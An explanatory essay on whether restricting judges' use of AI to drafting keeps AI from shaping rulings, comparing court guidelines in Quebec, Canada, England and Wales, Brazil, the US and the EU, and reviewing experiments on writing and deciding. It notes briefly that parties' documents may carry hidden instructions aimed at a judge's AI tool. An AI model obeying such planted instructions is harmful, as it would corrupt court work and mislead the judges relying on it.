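# Can restricting AI to drafting assistance keep it from shaping judicial decisions?

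## What a drafting limit is and the argument for it

A drafting limit is a rule that lets a judge use artificial intelligence (AI) to help write a ruling but not to decide the case. The judges of England and Wales adopted the idea in October 2026, when they promised that AI would "support but not replace judicial decision-making" in the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. The Council of Europe's commission on the efficiency of justice (CEPEJ) takes a similar position. Its *Guidelines on the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Courts* (2025) allow AI for preparatory work but reserve decisions, legal reasoning and the weighing of evidence for the judge. Some courts are stricter. CFJC Today reported that Quebec's courts also bar AI from formulating the reasons for a decision.

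The drafting assistance these rules permit ranges from correcting a judge's own sentences to writing the whole document. Wu (2026) reported in *The Washington Post* that Xavier Rodriguez, a federal trial judge in Texas, has an AI tool build a timeline from the court filings and may ask it for questions to put to the lawyers. In areas of law he knows well, he sometimes has it draft the ruling once he has decided. Schlegel's *You Already Know How to Do This* describes a narrower use by a British tax tribunal judge, who had AI condense the parties' submissions, disclosed this in the ruling, and stated that the AI had decided nothing.

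Both judges kept the decision for themselves, at least formally. The question is whether a judge still really makes the decision when a machine has written the text that the judge reads, edits and signs.

### How a judge makes a ruling

A ruling has two parts. The outcome is who wins and any sentence or sum of money the court orders. The reasons are the written explanation, including the findings of fact.

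The judge starts from the record, meaning the filings, exhibits and testimony, which can be enormous. In *Judging AI* (2025), Rodriguez described a Texas election-law trial he heard without a jury, with about 80 witnesses, nearly 1,000 exhibits and more than 5,000 pages of transcript. The judge uses the record to find the facts, deciding what happened where the parties disagree and often whom to believe. Then the judge applies the law to those facts and chooses the outcome. If the claimant wins money or the defendant goes to prison, someone must also decide the amount or the length of the term, because the law usually leaves a range. Finally, the judge gives reasons, so that the loser knows why they lost and an appeal court can check the decision.

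Judges disagree about which of these steps a machine could take over. Solovey, Flanagan and Chen, in *AI-Curiosity on the Bench*, held focus groups with 12 UK judges, five of them from the Supreme Court. One who deals with county court cases called fact-finding "the main part of our job" and was firm that humans should do it. Another thought that on appeal, where a lower court has already found the facts, setting them out was "extremely tedious" and a good job for AI. A third complained that three quarters of an English judgment consists of facts, statutes, case law and the parties' arguments, and wanted AI to write all of that so that the judge could add the decision.

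The list of steps also makes the work look more orderly than it is. A judge may start writing while still undecided, find that an argument doesn't work when written out, and go back to an earlier step. One participant in the same focus groups said that thinking the result through is a critical part of writing "the clever bit of a judgement".

### What a language model does with the request

A language model is an AI system that produces text in response to instructions; ChatGPT runs on one. Its developers train it on a vast body of text to learn statistical patterns. Given a request, it computes how probable each possible next fragment of text is, picks one, adds it, and repeats. Ferrari, Narang and Chien (2025), in *JudgeGPT*, point out that the picking involves chance, so the same request can yield different drafts. A judge who asks for a draft ruling therefore sees one of many that the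 model could have produced.

Every draft leaves out most of the record. To write one, the model has to select facts, order them, and supply the reasoning that leads from facts and law to a conclusion. Rodriguez's article gives a small example of selection. He asked an intern and an AI tool to summarise how kerbside voting works in Texas. The intern's summary ends by noting that the process may take upwards of 45 minutes. The tool's longer summary omits the 45 minutes and includes testimony that kerbside voting is as secure as voting indoors. The comparison is imperfect because the intern had only one witness's testimony from one day, while the tool searched everything. But both summaries cite the transcript for what they include, and a judge weighing the burden on disabled voters would form a rather different impression from each.

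The links are harder to see. After publishing his own findings in the election case, Rodriguez had the tool draft findings and conclusions on one free-speech challenge. The tool summarized documents 1,685 times and used the summaries to write a 12-page answer. Only two or three pages were relevant, and the rest covered other provisions and parties the court had already dismissed. The tool ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, and today's far more capable systems would probably produce much less irrelevant material.

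Another of Rodriguez's observations has less to do with the model's quality. The parties disagreed about which legal test governed the challenge, and the draft applied strict scrutiny, the demanding test that the plaintiffs wanted. Rodriguez had applied the same test, but he suspected that the tool applied it simply because the plaintiffs had filed more briefs. If his guess is right, the number of briefs determined a step in the draft's reasoning, and a reader could not tell this from the wording.

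### What counts as influence

A draft influences a ruling if the same judge, on the same record, would have ruled or reasoned differently with a different draft or none. Researchers can't observe this in a single case, because a judge who has read one draft cannot decide afresh with another, so they have to compare groups. One judge in the UK focus groups imagined a study in which a random half of the judges get AI help, but others objected that it would take "500 years to generate enough data".

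Suppose 200 judges read the same case file, and each is randomly assigned a draft ruling that either grants or refuses the claim. Of the 100 who receive a draft granting the claim, 60 grant it, compared with 45 of the 100 who receive a draft refusing it. Nothing else differs between the groups, so the drafts account for the difference of 15 rulings in 100.

If no judge reacts against a draft, then out of every hundred judges, 45 would grant the claim whichever draft they saw, 40 would refuse it whichever they saw, and 15 would follow the draft. If a few judges do rule against whatever draft they get, the draft changes more than 15 rulings, and 15 is the net figure after opposite changes cancel out. A judge among the 15 has seen only one draft and cannot know that the other would have led to the opposite ruling, so sincere reports of having decided independently are weak evidence.

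With groups of this size, chance alone could account for a good part of the gap, and the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 29 rulings in 100. Counting outcomes also misses changes in the reasons for a ruling. A judge who would have granted the claim anyway may still adopt the draft's version of the facts, which is the version an appeal court will read.

A draft can influence a ruling without making it worse. Suppose the law, properly applied, favours the claimant in the example. Then the draft granting the claim led 15 more judges in 100 to the right answer than the draft refusing it did. One of the UK judges hoped for this kind of help from a tool that would warn the court that a provision was no longer in force. Calling an influence harmful requires an independent standard of the correct ruling, and in hard cases the correct ruling is what is in dispute.

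It also matters how a draft influences a judge. A judge may change a decision because the draft contains a good reason, or because of its wording, its confident tone, or the fact that one answer was already on the page. An experimenter can try to separate these causes by keeping the reasons the same and varying only the presentation. Any change in the rulings would then come from the presentation. In *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help*, Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman argue that even the screen's design shapes how judges use a model's text.

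Persuasion by a good reason seems harmless, since lawyers persuade judges that way every day, although the other side can reply to a lawyer's argument and usually can't reply to a draft the judge reads in private. Influence from a draft's wording or position is harder to defend, because it gives the losing party nothing to answer. A good draft can have this influence too. The Daily Journal's *The art of judging in the era of AI* points out that obviously defective output puts a judge on guard while excellent output may not, so the influence could grow as the tools improve.

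### Why courts want the limit

The main reason to use AI for drafting is that judges have little time. Brazil had about 83.8 million active cases in 2023, and according to Ferrari and colleagues, the average judge there closes more than 2,000 cases a year, or 8.6 final rulings per working day. In an eight-hour day, that leaves less than an hour per ruling, before any hearings or interim orders. Much of the writing is also repetitive, because many judgments are nearly identical.

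McCormack (2026), in *The horror isn't AI, it's what we're doing without it*, argues forcefully for AI drafting in American courts. A former chief justice of Michigan, she describes a single mother whose motion has sat in a pile for 14 months and a prisoner whose motion has waited two years because nobody has had time to read it. She also cites a Gallup finding that only 35% of Americans have confidence in their courts. She hopes and expects that faster courts will win some of it back, though Gallup did not measure this. The delays still do real harm, and people who object to AI drafting need an answer to them.

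Easier drafting might also make written reasons more common. Re (2024), in *Artificial Authorship and Judicial Opinions*, predicts that opinions will become easier to produce and more evenly supplied, so litigants who now get a bare order might get an explanation. He also expects opinions to be less deliberative, which would be a substantial loss if deliberation is part of the purpose of giving reasons.

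Another argument for a drafting limit is that the judge still answers for the ruling, which carries the judge's name. Lord Justice Birss of the English Court of Appeal, in Law360's *AI Makes My Judgments Better, Justice Birss Says*, called it "obviously ridiculous" that a judge might blame the AI for citing a case that does not exist. A total ban on AI would also keep the judge responsible, but it would give up the saved time. Letting AI decide cases would save even more time but leave no person to answer for the result, which some of the UK judges thought people would not accept in serious matters such as taking children from their families. A drafting limit is meant to keep most of the savings while leaving a human responsible, and it is easy to see why courts like it.

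### The five claims

The promise holds only if five claims about how judges work are true. Supporters rarely set out all five together.

1. *Writing is separable from deciding.* On this view the judge makes up their mind and the text merely records the result. Schlegel (2025), in *AI in Chambers*, a workflow by a US appellate judge, has the AI prepare a first draft only "once a position is set". Rodriguez relies on the same order of work. In 2025 he wrote that he would not currently use AI to draft orders that he would file; by April 2026 he sometimes did, with the decision made first. If deciding really is over by then, the draft cannot change the outcome, whatever pull its wording has.

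2. *A judge who reads a draft still judges independently.* If writing turns out to be part of deciding, the limit depends heavily on this. CEPEJ's guidelines provide that AI output never binds a judge and that a judge need not justify departing from it. Those are protections for the freedom to disagree. The claim is stronger, because it assumes that judges use the freedom, and depart from what they would otherwise have ruled only when the draft gives them a good reason.

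3. *Judges have long used drafts by others and still decided.* American law clerks, lawyers whom a court or judge employs to research cases and often to draft rulings, are the standard comparison. McCormack says that US courts have worked this way for over a century without anyone calling it abdication. Schlegel tells judges, in the ABA Journal's *How do judges use generative AI*, to treat AI like a first-year clerk. The custom is not universal: most of the UK Supreme Court judges in the focus groups write their own judgments. And a century without complaint does not establish that clerks' drafts had no influence, only that people tolerated whatever influence they had.

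4. *Review catches mistakes.* Schlegel's advice is to double-check everything, and CEPEJ likewise wants judges to review all output thoroughly. One UK judge did catch a model reversing the holding of a case in language plainly taken from the case itself, but noted that the answer would have looked very plausible to someone who did not already know it was wrong. Another would not trust a tool to summarise anything unfamiliar. This is awkward for the argument, since a good part of the saving is supposed to come from material that the judge has not had time to read.

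5. *Judges stay within the limit, and breaches come to light.* Some do come to light. apd.cat's *The CGPJ opens proceedings against a judge who used ChatGPT* concerns a Spanish judge who forgot to delete his questions to the chatbot from a ruling; the proposed penalty was fifteen days' suspension and a fine of 501 euros, while prosecutors wanted the matter dropped. In the United States a federal judge withdrew an opinion after a lawyer spotted invented quotations, a case that Schlegel, in *Judges Using AI Wrongly Is Not Just a Problem*, cites as a warning. In both cases there was something on the page to find. A judge who adopted a clean, accurate draft before forming any view of the case would leave no such trace.

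## Where court rules draw the line

Courts have taken quite different approaches to limiting judges' use of AI. One is to list the tasks that AI may and may not do. Another is to let AI improve a paragraph the judge has written but not write one itself. A looser approach lets judges use AI much as they like, provided they check the result and take responsibility for it. Most rules combine these approaches.

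Six uses bring out the differences.

- *Chronology.* AI reads the filings and lists the events by date.
- *Evidence summary.* AI condenses what each side's witnesses and documents say.
- *Polishing.* The judge writes the ruling and AI corrects or rephrases it.
- *Dictated outcome.* The judge tells the AI who wins, perhaps with a reason or two, and it writes the ruling.
- *Full draft.* AI receives the file and writes the whole ruling, including who wins.
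- *Suggested sentence.* The judge opens a template in which AI has already filled in a prison term.

In all six the judge reads the text, edits it and signs.

### Rules that sort by task

Quebec has the most detailed list of what judges should and shouldn't use AI for. The Tribunaux judiciaires du Québec's *Lignes directrices sur l'utilisation de l'intelligence artificielle générative par les juges* are joint guidelines that the province's four courts published in September 2026. They advise judges against using AI to reason about the law, analyse the facts, weigh evidence, decide the outcome or write any part of the reasons. They allow a few accessory tasks: correcting language, preparing a chronology of facts the judge has already identified, writing a strictly descriptive summary of a document or testimony, and searching within a specific document. The judge has to check every result against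 the source.

It is less clear how binding the guidelines are. They are formally recommendations, so press reports of a ban overstated them a little. One clause lists drafting reasons among the uses that are "not recommended", but the next prohibits judges from using AI to formulate reasons at all. The four chief judges sounded firmer still in the press release, the Tribunaux judiciaires du Québec's *Utilisation de l'intelligence artificielle générative par les juges* (2026), declaring that generative AI cannot do even part of the judging.

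The Canadian Judicial Council, which oversees the country's federally appointed judges, replaced its 2024 AI guidelines in October 2026. *IA : le Conseil canadien de la magistrature trace la ligne rouge* (Vernier, 2026) describes three categories of use. Judges may use AI for drafting help, chronologies of undisputed facts, summaries that they then check, and improvements to the form of a text they wrote themselves. They may also use it to spot inconsistencies in the evidence, find the usual range of sentences or damages, and translate draft reasons, but these uses are riskier and require independent verification. They may not let AI resolve questions of law or fact, assess credibility, exercise discretion, or decide guilt or sentence. *Canadian Judicial Council releases AI and digital evidence guidelines* (Mach, 2026) notes that the 2024 edition was meant to raise awareness of the risks,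 while the new one is meant to encourage judges to use AI.

Judges of Quebec's Superior Court and Court of Appeal are subject to both documents, which disagree on whether a judge may use AI even to fix the grammar of a ruling. The Council permits such polishing, but Quebec's guidelines permit it only for texts other than draft judgments. The conflict is mostly theoretical for now, because the Council also forbids judges to put court documents into tools that the court does not control, and Quebec's courts have not yet deployed a tool of their own.

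The Supreme Court of India published a much blunter proposal for comment in June 2026. The draft regulations would prohibit using AI to reach decisions, according to *Supreme Court Publishes Draft Regulations On AI Use In Judiciary, Invites Feedback* (Bakshi, 2026). That wording plainly covers a judge who has a model choose the outcome and write the full draft, but it does not obviously cover one who has already reached a decision and wants only the text.

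A task's name often doesn't tell you how much judgment the task involves, which limits how well a list of tasks works. In a dismissal case, for example, both sides might agree that the employee arrived late four times in February, complained about safety on 3 March and lost her job on 10 March. A chronology with only the March events makes the dismissal look like retaliation, but adding the February events may make it look like ordinary discipline. Both versions meet the Canadian Council's condition because every fact is undisputed, and a judge who sees the shorter one may never look for the February events.

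Quebec's condition deals with this by requiring the judge to pick the events. But it also removes most of the benefit, because a judge who has found all the relevant events has already read the file, and the AI only has to sort them.

Evidence summaries raise the same problem in a harder form, and Quebec's courts recognised it. Their guidelines allow AI to help with descriptive selection, which reports what someone said or wrote, and in what order, in a way the judge can verify. AI must leave normative selection, which determines what is relevant, decisive or credible, to the judge. But a summary has to be shorter than the original, and the usual reason for leaving something out is that it matters less. When Rodriguez's tool left the 45-minute wait out of its summary of the Texas voting testimony, the omission was a judgment about relevance, whether or not anyone intended it, even if everything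 the summary included was descriptive.

A judge could partly avoid this problem by fixing the selection in advance, for example by asking for every date, sum of money and waiting time a witness mentioned. This leaves little for the AI to select, and the judge can check the answer with a text search. It would help less with testimony whose importance lies in how the parts fit together.

### The complaint about Quebec's list

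Dmitry Shniger, a Toronto lawyer who studies how to make legal rules usable, told Canadian Lawyer that he agreed with the substance of Quebec's guidelines but was "very disappointed with the form" (*Quebec's judicial AI guidelines tell judges only what not to do*, 2026). He argues that good guidance should explain both how to use a tool and how not to. In his view, Quebec's guidelines list prohibitions and risks, leaving judges to avoid AI whenever the rules are unclear or to conclude that they cannot use it and comply.

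That description is a bit unfair, since the guidelines do list permitted uses and an annex takes the judge through an eight-step self-assessment. Shniger has a much better point about what happens when a judge tries to use the permissions. If a judge wants a summary of a witness's testimony, the guidelines advise against giving the tool a recording of the hearing, because no one has yet evaluated transcription tools for the courts. They also advise against giving it the judge's notes on a pending case. Documents from the parties may contain hidden instructions to the AI, so the judge must vet them first, and Shniger complains that the guidelines do not explain how. Even the annex states that very little material from a judge's deliberations escapes the confidentiality rules. He concludes that little remains except corrections and fixing mechanical mistakes, and Quebec excludes even the corrections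 for draft judgments.

Most of these obstacles, however, concern secrecy rather than a draft's influence on the judge. A secure tool inside the courts' own systems would remove many of them. The advice against drafting reasons would remain, and Shniger does not object to it.

He objects on principle to confining AI to descriptive summaries, since this gives up what he regards as its strength, pointing out inconsistencies. The Canadian Judicial Council's newer text is closer to what he wants. It allows judges to use AI to look for inconsistencies if they verify the result independently. Quebec still has a reason for caution, because a judge who is told that a witness contradicted herself is a step closer to disbelieving her. If a tool flags six contradictions on one side and two on the other, its output implies something about credibility even if it never mentions credibility.

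*Des balises IA qui disent surtout quoi ne pas faire* (Vernier, 2026) reports that Shniger would also have made training compulsory before judges use the tools. Quebec's guidelines commit the courts to offering periodic training but do not make it a condition of use. Training would help judges word their requests and check the answers, but it would not settle which facts belong in a summary.

### Rules that ask who wrote first

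The optional annex to the Tribunaux judiciaires du Québec's guidelines focuses instead on the order of work. It has judges ask themselves whether they formulated their own analysis before consulting the tool, avoided using its text as the starting point for their analysis or reasons, and kept a record of their earlier thinking. Unless every answer is yes, the annex advises them to abstain. It groups these questions under "cognitive anchoring", which the courts seem to use for the influence of any text seen early on, not just a number.

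This comes close to deciding first, where the judge records the outcome and main reasons before seeing any AI draft. But the annex is not binding, so a judge may adapt or ignore it.

In ruling T-323 of 2024, Colombia's Constitutional Court gave legal weight to whether a judge had reached his decision before consulting AI. The judge, hearing an appeal about medical costs for an autistic child, had asked ChatGPT questions and included the answers in his ruling. The Court found that ChatGPT had not replaced him, because he had reached and reasoned his decision before he consulted it. The Court still told judges to be transparent about such use and to verify the tool's output, and it ordered the judiciary's governing body to issue guidance.

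Under a rule of this kind, a judge may use AI to polish a draft, because the judge's text comes first, but not to write the full draft or suggest a sentence. Dictating an outcome for the AI to write up falls in between, because the judge supplies the result and the AI supplies most of the reasons. Which side it falls closer to depends on how much the judge dictates. "Dismissed, out of time, and the letter of 4 May did not restart the clock" includes the argument, but a judge who dictates only "dismissed" leaves the model to produce one, which it will probably do.

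Applied strictly, the rule would also stop AI from producing chronologies and evidence summaries, because the machine writes those first too. These are two of its most useful and apparently harmless applications. Quebec's annex avoids this by exempting purely descriptive material, but it is again difficult to decide what counts as descriptive.

Polishing a judge's wording can also change its substance. If a judge writes that a witness "seemed unsure" and the tool suggests "was evasive", the crisper wording changes the finding. Quebec's guidelines allow only purely linguistic changes for this reason, but a judge who accepts forty small edits in a row could easily miss one that alters a finding.

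A rule that judges must decide before using AI has the advantage that a court can check whether they followed it. A colleague or investigator can't inspect a judge's state of mind but could read a dated note of the outcome and main reasons, saved before the first request to the AI. Without such a note, a reviewer would have to infer the order of work from the finished ruling, which usually presents its reasons first and its conclusion last, whatever order the judge worked in.

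### Rules that rely on the judge's responsibility

The rules in England and Wales place responsibility mainly on the judge who signs the decision. Under the October 2026 position statement, the responsible judge must review, verify and approve every AI output used in judicial work and "remains fully accountable" (quoted in Rose, 2026, *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use*). Judges may use only approved tools, and have piloted AI for tasks including summaries, chronologies and document analysis.

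The statement also bars AI from determining the outcome of a case or displacing judicial reasoning, the assessment of evidence or the exercise of discretion, according to Scottish Legal News' *England: Judiciary sets out safeguards for use of AI*. Separate guidance for individual judges says AI may be helpful for summarising long texts and for administration, but warns against using it for legal research or analysis, according to *AI and the Judiciary*, a note by the law firm Wiggin. Neither document gives a judge a clear answer about a dictated outcome, partly because the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary wrote the position statement to guide senior judges and officials on adopting the tools.

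The US federal courts' interim guidance of July 2025 permits judges and staff to experiment with AI but cautions them against delegating core judicial functions, such as deciding cases. It calls for them to verify all output independently because they remain accountable for it. It also urges particular care with novel legal questions and encourages individual courts to adopt their own policies.

Taken alone, a rule about responsibility permits all six uses, because a judge can check, approve and answer for a full draft just as for a suggested sentence. Any exclusion therefore has to come from phrases such as "determine the outcome" and "core judicial functions", which are ambiguous. Suppose a judge gives the model the file, receives a draft that dismisses the claim, reads it carefully, agrees and signs. Formally, the judge determined the outcome, because nothing had legal effect until the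 signature. But if "determine" means reaching the answer first, the model determined it. The English and American texts exclude the full draft only on the second reading, and a judge could adopt the first in good faith.

A rule that holds judges responsible for their rulings covers uses of AI that nobody thought to list, doesn't go out of date with each new model, and gives judges a strong reason to look for errors. But it doesn't change the draft a judge reads when deciding, so a judge who would gladly answer for a ruling may still have reached it because of the draft.

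It also depends on someone being able to ask questions afterwards, and the rules on this vary. Under the Canadian Judicial Council's guidelines, Mach explains, individual judges will not usually have to disclose their use of AI, just as they don't disclose help from law clerks or a spelling checker. Instead, the courts as institutions must be ready to explain which tools they use and how they oversee them. A losing party would learn that the court has an approved drafting tool, but not whether it drafted paragraph 30. Brazil's Resolution 615 of 2025 also lets judges choose whether to mention in a ruling that generative AI helped write it, but it requires the court's internal system to log the use automatically for monitoring and possible audit, so an investigator would have a record to start from.

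### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act regulates the tools, classing certain AI systems as high-risk, which subjects them to duties without banning them. Under point 8(a) of Annex III, this class includes systems intended to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a specific set of facts. Recital 61, an explanatory passage, adds that AI may support a judge's decision-making but must not replace it. The recital excludes purely administrative aids, such as software that removes names from published judgments, from the high-risk class.

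Article 6(3) then exempts a listed system from the high-risk class if it poses no significant risk of harm, including by not materially influencing the outcome of a decision. Two of the four qualifying situations are relevant here. In one, the system improves the result of work a human has already completed. In the other, it performs a task that is only preparatory to the assessment. A system that profiles individuals cannot use the exemption.

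Software that polishes text easily fits the provision on completed human work. A tool that builds chronologies seems preparatory, although its maker would have to explain why choosing the events doesn't count as interpreting the facts. A system that writes full drafts or recommends sentences is applying the law to facts and belongs in the high-risk class. The difficult case is again the one where the judge dictates the outcome and the tool writes the reasons. Its maker could argue that the judge had completed the decision and the tool merely expressed it. The reply is that the reasons were not complete until the tool supplied them.

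The exemption assumes that preparatory work does not materially influence outcomes, but the chronology in the dismissal case above was preparatory and could easily have changed the result. Under Quebec's guidelines, judges should not use AI where it has the *effect* of determining the outcome, but a single judge cannot observe that effect. The maker of a tool could test for it by running a randomised comparison of drafts before selling the tool. The Act requires a provider that claims the exemption to document its assessment, but not to run such an experiment.

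The Act requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it. These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest. An ordinary chatbot used by a judge is harder to classify, because the Act classifies a system by the purpose its provider intended, and the provider of a general chatbot did not build it for courts.

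### How the rules treat the six uses

The table compares the five sets of rules that address judges directly and in some detail. "Silent" means that the rules do not deal with the use specifically, and "unclear" means that they bear on it without settling it. Brazil's resolution, as Ferrari and colleagues describe it, prohibits a few uses outright, such as predicting from personality traits whether someone will reoffend, and attaches safeguards to others that it ranks as high-risk. The English and American requirement to check all output applies to every use in the table.

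| Use | Quebec courts | Canadian Judicial Council | England and Wales | Brazil | US federal courts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronology | Only of facts the judge has identified | Yes, if undisputed | In pilots | Low-risk | Silent |
| Evidence summary | Only if purely descriptive | Yes, then check | Yes, then check | Low-risk unless it weighs the evidence | Silent |
| Polishing | Not for draft judgments | Yes | Silent | Low-risk | Silent |
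| Dictated outcome | Advised against | Unclear | Unclear | Low-risk if it follows the judge's instructions | Silent |
| Full draft | Advised against | No | No | High-risk; the judge must direct and review it | Cautioned against |
| Suggested sentence | Advised against | A range, with verification | Unclear | High-risk | Unclear |

None of the rules in the table lets a model's full draft stand as the decision, though Brazil's does this by requiring the judge's direction and review. Rules that mention chronologies and summaries generally accept them, even though preparing them involves a lot of selection. This is probably because they look like clerical work.

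The Canadian Council's otherwise careful scheme does not cover sentences suggested by AI. A judge may use AI to find the usual range, say 12 to 24 months, but may not let it decide the sentence. A template that already reads "18 months" falls between the two, because it is narrower than a range but the judge can still change it. Quebec's guidelines come closer to covering this case, because they advise against AI text that steers the outcome as well as text that determines it.

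Court rules disagree most sharply over whether AI may write the reasons once the judge has decided the outcome. Brazil's resolution classes using AI to write supporting text for a ruling as low-risk, provided that the judge supervises it, gives the instructions, especially on the merits, and settles the final version. In Quebec, a judge who has already decided the outcome should still write the reasons unaided. The caseload of Brazil's judges partly explains the difference. But the two positions also depend on whether writing can be separated from deciding. If it can, Brazil's rule gives up very little, but otherwise Quebec is protecting a part of deciding that is lost when a judge only dictates the outcome.

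## Whether writing the reasons can be separated from deciding

Brazil's rule lets AI write the reasons once the judge has settled the result. This does little harm if judges have finished deciding by then, but many say they haven't.

### Rulings that won't write

American judges say "it won't write" when they can't justify a chosen result in a professionally acceptable way. Alvin Rubin, a federal appeals judge, described in 1981 how this usually happens after the judges have read the briefs, studied the record, decided to affirm or reverse, and started on the opinion. Drawing on her years on the federal appeals court in Washington, Wald (1995) wrote in *The Rhetoric of Results and the Results of Rhetoric* that it was "not so unusual" to switch the rationale or even the result midway for this reason. The Federal Judicial Center's *Judicial Writing Manual* lists imposing discipline on the author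 as one of the three functions of a written opinion.

Richard Posner, another federal appeals judge, offered an explanation in 1995. Reasoning that seemed sound in the head may look half-baked on paper, because the writer begins to read it as an outsider would. Many writers also have only a general idea of what they will write until they start. He thought that writing somehow connects the pen to the unconscious, and he wrote of judges who only edit, "The link is lost to the judge who does not write." He held a similar view in Posner (2013), where he told appeals judges that writing opinions "cannot be divorced from decision making".

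Oldfather (2008), in *Writing, Cognition, and the Nature of the Judicial Function*, connects these remarks to research on how people write. The psychologists Carl Bereiter and Marlene Scardamalia distinguish "knowledge telling", in which a writer sets down what she already knows, from "knowledge transforming", in which a problem with the words exposes a problem with the thought. For example, a writer might see that readers won't understand a key term, try to define it, and realise that she has no clear concept behind it, so that she has to rethink the whole point. Knowledge transforming is presumably what happens when a judge finds that a ruling won't write.

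The judges' accounts agree closely, but they are recollections, and none of the judges counted how often writing changed their minds. People who take pride in their writing may also overrate how much it helps them. Oldfather himself thinks that writing seldom changes who wins and more often changes the rationale or the phrasing.

Judging doesn't require writing. Trial judges rule on objections to evidence in seconds, and English appeal judges traditionally gave their rulings aloud as soon as the lawyers had finished. But unlike a judge who asks a model for the reasons, a judge who gives them aloud still has to compose them, and may notice halfway through a sentence that an argument fails.

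### Deciding first and justifying afterwards

Philosophers of law have made a respectable case that writing the reasons can be separated from deciding. In 1961 Richard Wasserstrom distinguished how a judge arrives at a result, which he called the process of discovery, from how the judge shows that the law supports it, the process of justification. Martin Golding later drew a comparison with science. The chemist August Kekulé reportedly got the idea that benzene is a ring while dozing in front of a fire, but that has no bearing on whether benzene is a ring. Golding argued that a ruling should likewise be judged by whether the stated reasons support it, even if the judge started from a hunch. On this account, it hardly matters who drafts the reasons as long as they are good.

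Experiments with judges give some support to the idea that they decide first and write reasons afterwards. In *Blinking on the Bench* (2007), Chris Guthrie, Jeffrey Rachlinski and Andrew Wistrich concluded that the judges they tested "largely based their judgments on intuition", though the judges had some ability to override it by deliberating. If a judge reaches the result quickly and then writes reasons to fit it, an AI draft only replaces one after-the-fact justification with another.

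An experiment with American federal judges suggests that judges' stated reasons can differ greatly from their real ones. In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave judges an appeal from an international tribunal, varying a weak precedent and legally irrelevant characteristics of the defendant. The precedent had no detectable effect. Judges upheld one defendant's conviction at a rate 45 percentage points higher than the other's, yet their written reasons discussed the precedent and policy and never mentioned the defendant's characteristics.

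That result is rather fragile. Spamann and Klöhn had only 32 judges, who spent 55 minutes on the case. Klerman et al. gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide a car accident case and found no effect of sympathy, and at best weak evidence that the law mattered. Still, few researchers in the field would be surprised that irrelevant factors influence judges. *Judging the Judiciary by the Numbers* (Rachlinski and Wistrich, 2017) reviews a wide range of experiments and field studies that found such influences.

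Even if the 45-point gap is real, it doesn't show that writing has no effect on deciding. The judges wrote their reasons after giving a verdict they could no longer revise, so they had no chance to change a ruling they found they couldn't justify in writing. The research on intuition doesn't support a relaxed attitude to drafting either. Guthrie and his colleagues advised judges to use deliberation to check their intuitions where these are likely to mislead. If first answers come quickly and are sometimes wrong, judges need a later stage to catch the errors, and many already have one when they write their reasons.

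Oldfather's position lies between the two views and seems the most plausible. In some cases the law is clear, and writing the opinion doesn't change the decision. If a convicted defendant's only argument on appeal is that the jury shouldn't have believed the main witness, the defendant will lose no matter who drafts the opinion. In other cases, typically ones that require careful legal reasoning, writing improves the decision.

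Oldfather also thinks that writing can make some decisions worse. In experiments, people who are asked to describe a face are worse at recognising it afterwards, because they concentrate on the features that are easy to put into words. Writing may affect judgments about a witness's credibility in a similar way. He admits that the research behind this worry is exceptionally thin, and none of it involved judges. Delegating the writing could let a judge assess the witness without putting the assessment into words, but the published explanation would then have even less to do with the judge's actual grounds. For such cases, Oldfather suggests that the judge list the factors considered without trying to say how much weight each one had.

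Judges can't always tell beforehand which rulings are easy enough for AI to draft and which they should write themselves. A case may look easy until the judge is partway through writing the reasons, and a judge who leaves the writing to AI may never discover the difficulty.

### Experiments on writing reasons first

The best direct evidence comes from experiments that Zhuang Liu, a legal scholar, ran with serving judges from Zhejiang Province in eastern China. In *Formality, Procedure, and Judicial Behavior* (2016), Liu gave 81 of them a case designed to set sympathy against the law. A poor man taking his pregnant wife to hospital on a motorcycle hits someone. The victim spends 56 days in hospital and loses more income than the rider can easily repay. Chinese law called for full compensation. Liu randomly assigned 44 judges to decide before giving reasons and 37 to write reasons before deciding.

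Of the judges who decided first, 14 (32%) ordered full compensation, compared with 24 (65%) of those who wrote first. Because the groups were small, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 12 to 54 percentage points. The average award was about 138,000 yuan among judges who decided first and about 183,000 yuan among those who wrote first.

All the judges gave reasons, so the difference came from whether they did so before or after deciding. Those who decided first were less law-abiding and more confident that they were right, at 69% on average against 56%. Liu suspects that they had talked themselves into the result while justifying it. This is a problem for the recommendation that judges settle on a position and then have AI write it up. A rule that judges must decide before they see a draft would also have to require them to work out their reasons before seeing it.

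The judges were volunteers from an academic writing class, with an average age of 32, so they may have been unusually responsive to a writing task. Liu also deliberately chose a close case, and the order of writing and deciding would probably matter much less in a routine one.

Liu's second experiment, with 145 judges, tested whether writing reasons first reduces the effect of an irrelevant fact. In the case they read, three men rob a woman and flee on a motorcycle. She chases them in her car and hits them, killing one. The judges had to decide whether this was lawful self-defence or manslaughter, and what sentence to give. Some also read that the woman was an official and that the stolen money was a bribe, which another court would deal with separately. Liu had some judges decide at once, some write reasons first, and some wait a minute before deciding.

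| Procedure | Average sentence, no mention of bribe | Average sentence, bribe mentioned | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide at once | 0.74 years | 2.04 years | 1.30 years |
| Write reasons first | 0.62 years | 0.96 years | 0.34 years |
| Wait a minute first | 0.65 years | 0.98 years | 0.33 years |

Writing the reasons first seems to have removed about three quarters of the bribe's effect on sentences, but the reduction was significant only at the 10% level, so it could be due to chance. The effect on convictions is even less clear. Among judges who decided at once, the conviction rate was 71% when the bribe was mentioned and 56% when it was not, but each group had only about 25 judges, so the difference could easily be noise.

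Liu checked whether writing makes judges less responsive to everything. In a theft case, he told some of the judges that the defendant had a recent conviction for theft, which Chinese law treats as a ground for a longer sentence. The conviction added roughly a year to the sentence whether the judges decided at once, wrote their reasons first or waited. So writing didn't seem to weaken the effect of a fact that was supposed to count.

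The result for waiting is the most relevant to the drafting limit. If a minute's pause works as well as writing, the benefit may come from thinking rather than from composing sentences. In that case, a judge could think for a minute and then leave the writing to a machine, which would support Brazil's rule. But it would be wrong to treat a pause as equivalent to writing a real opinion.

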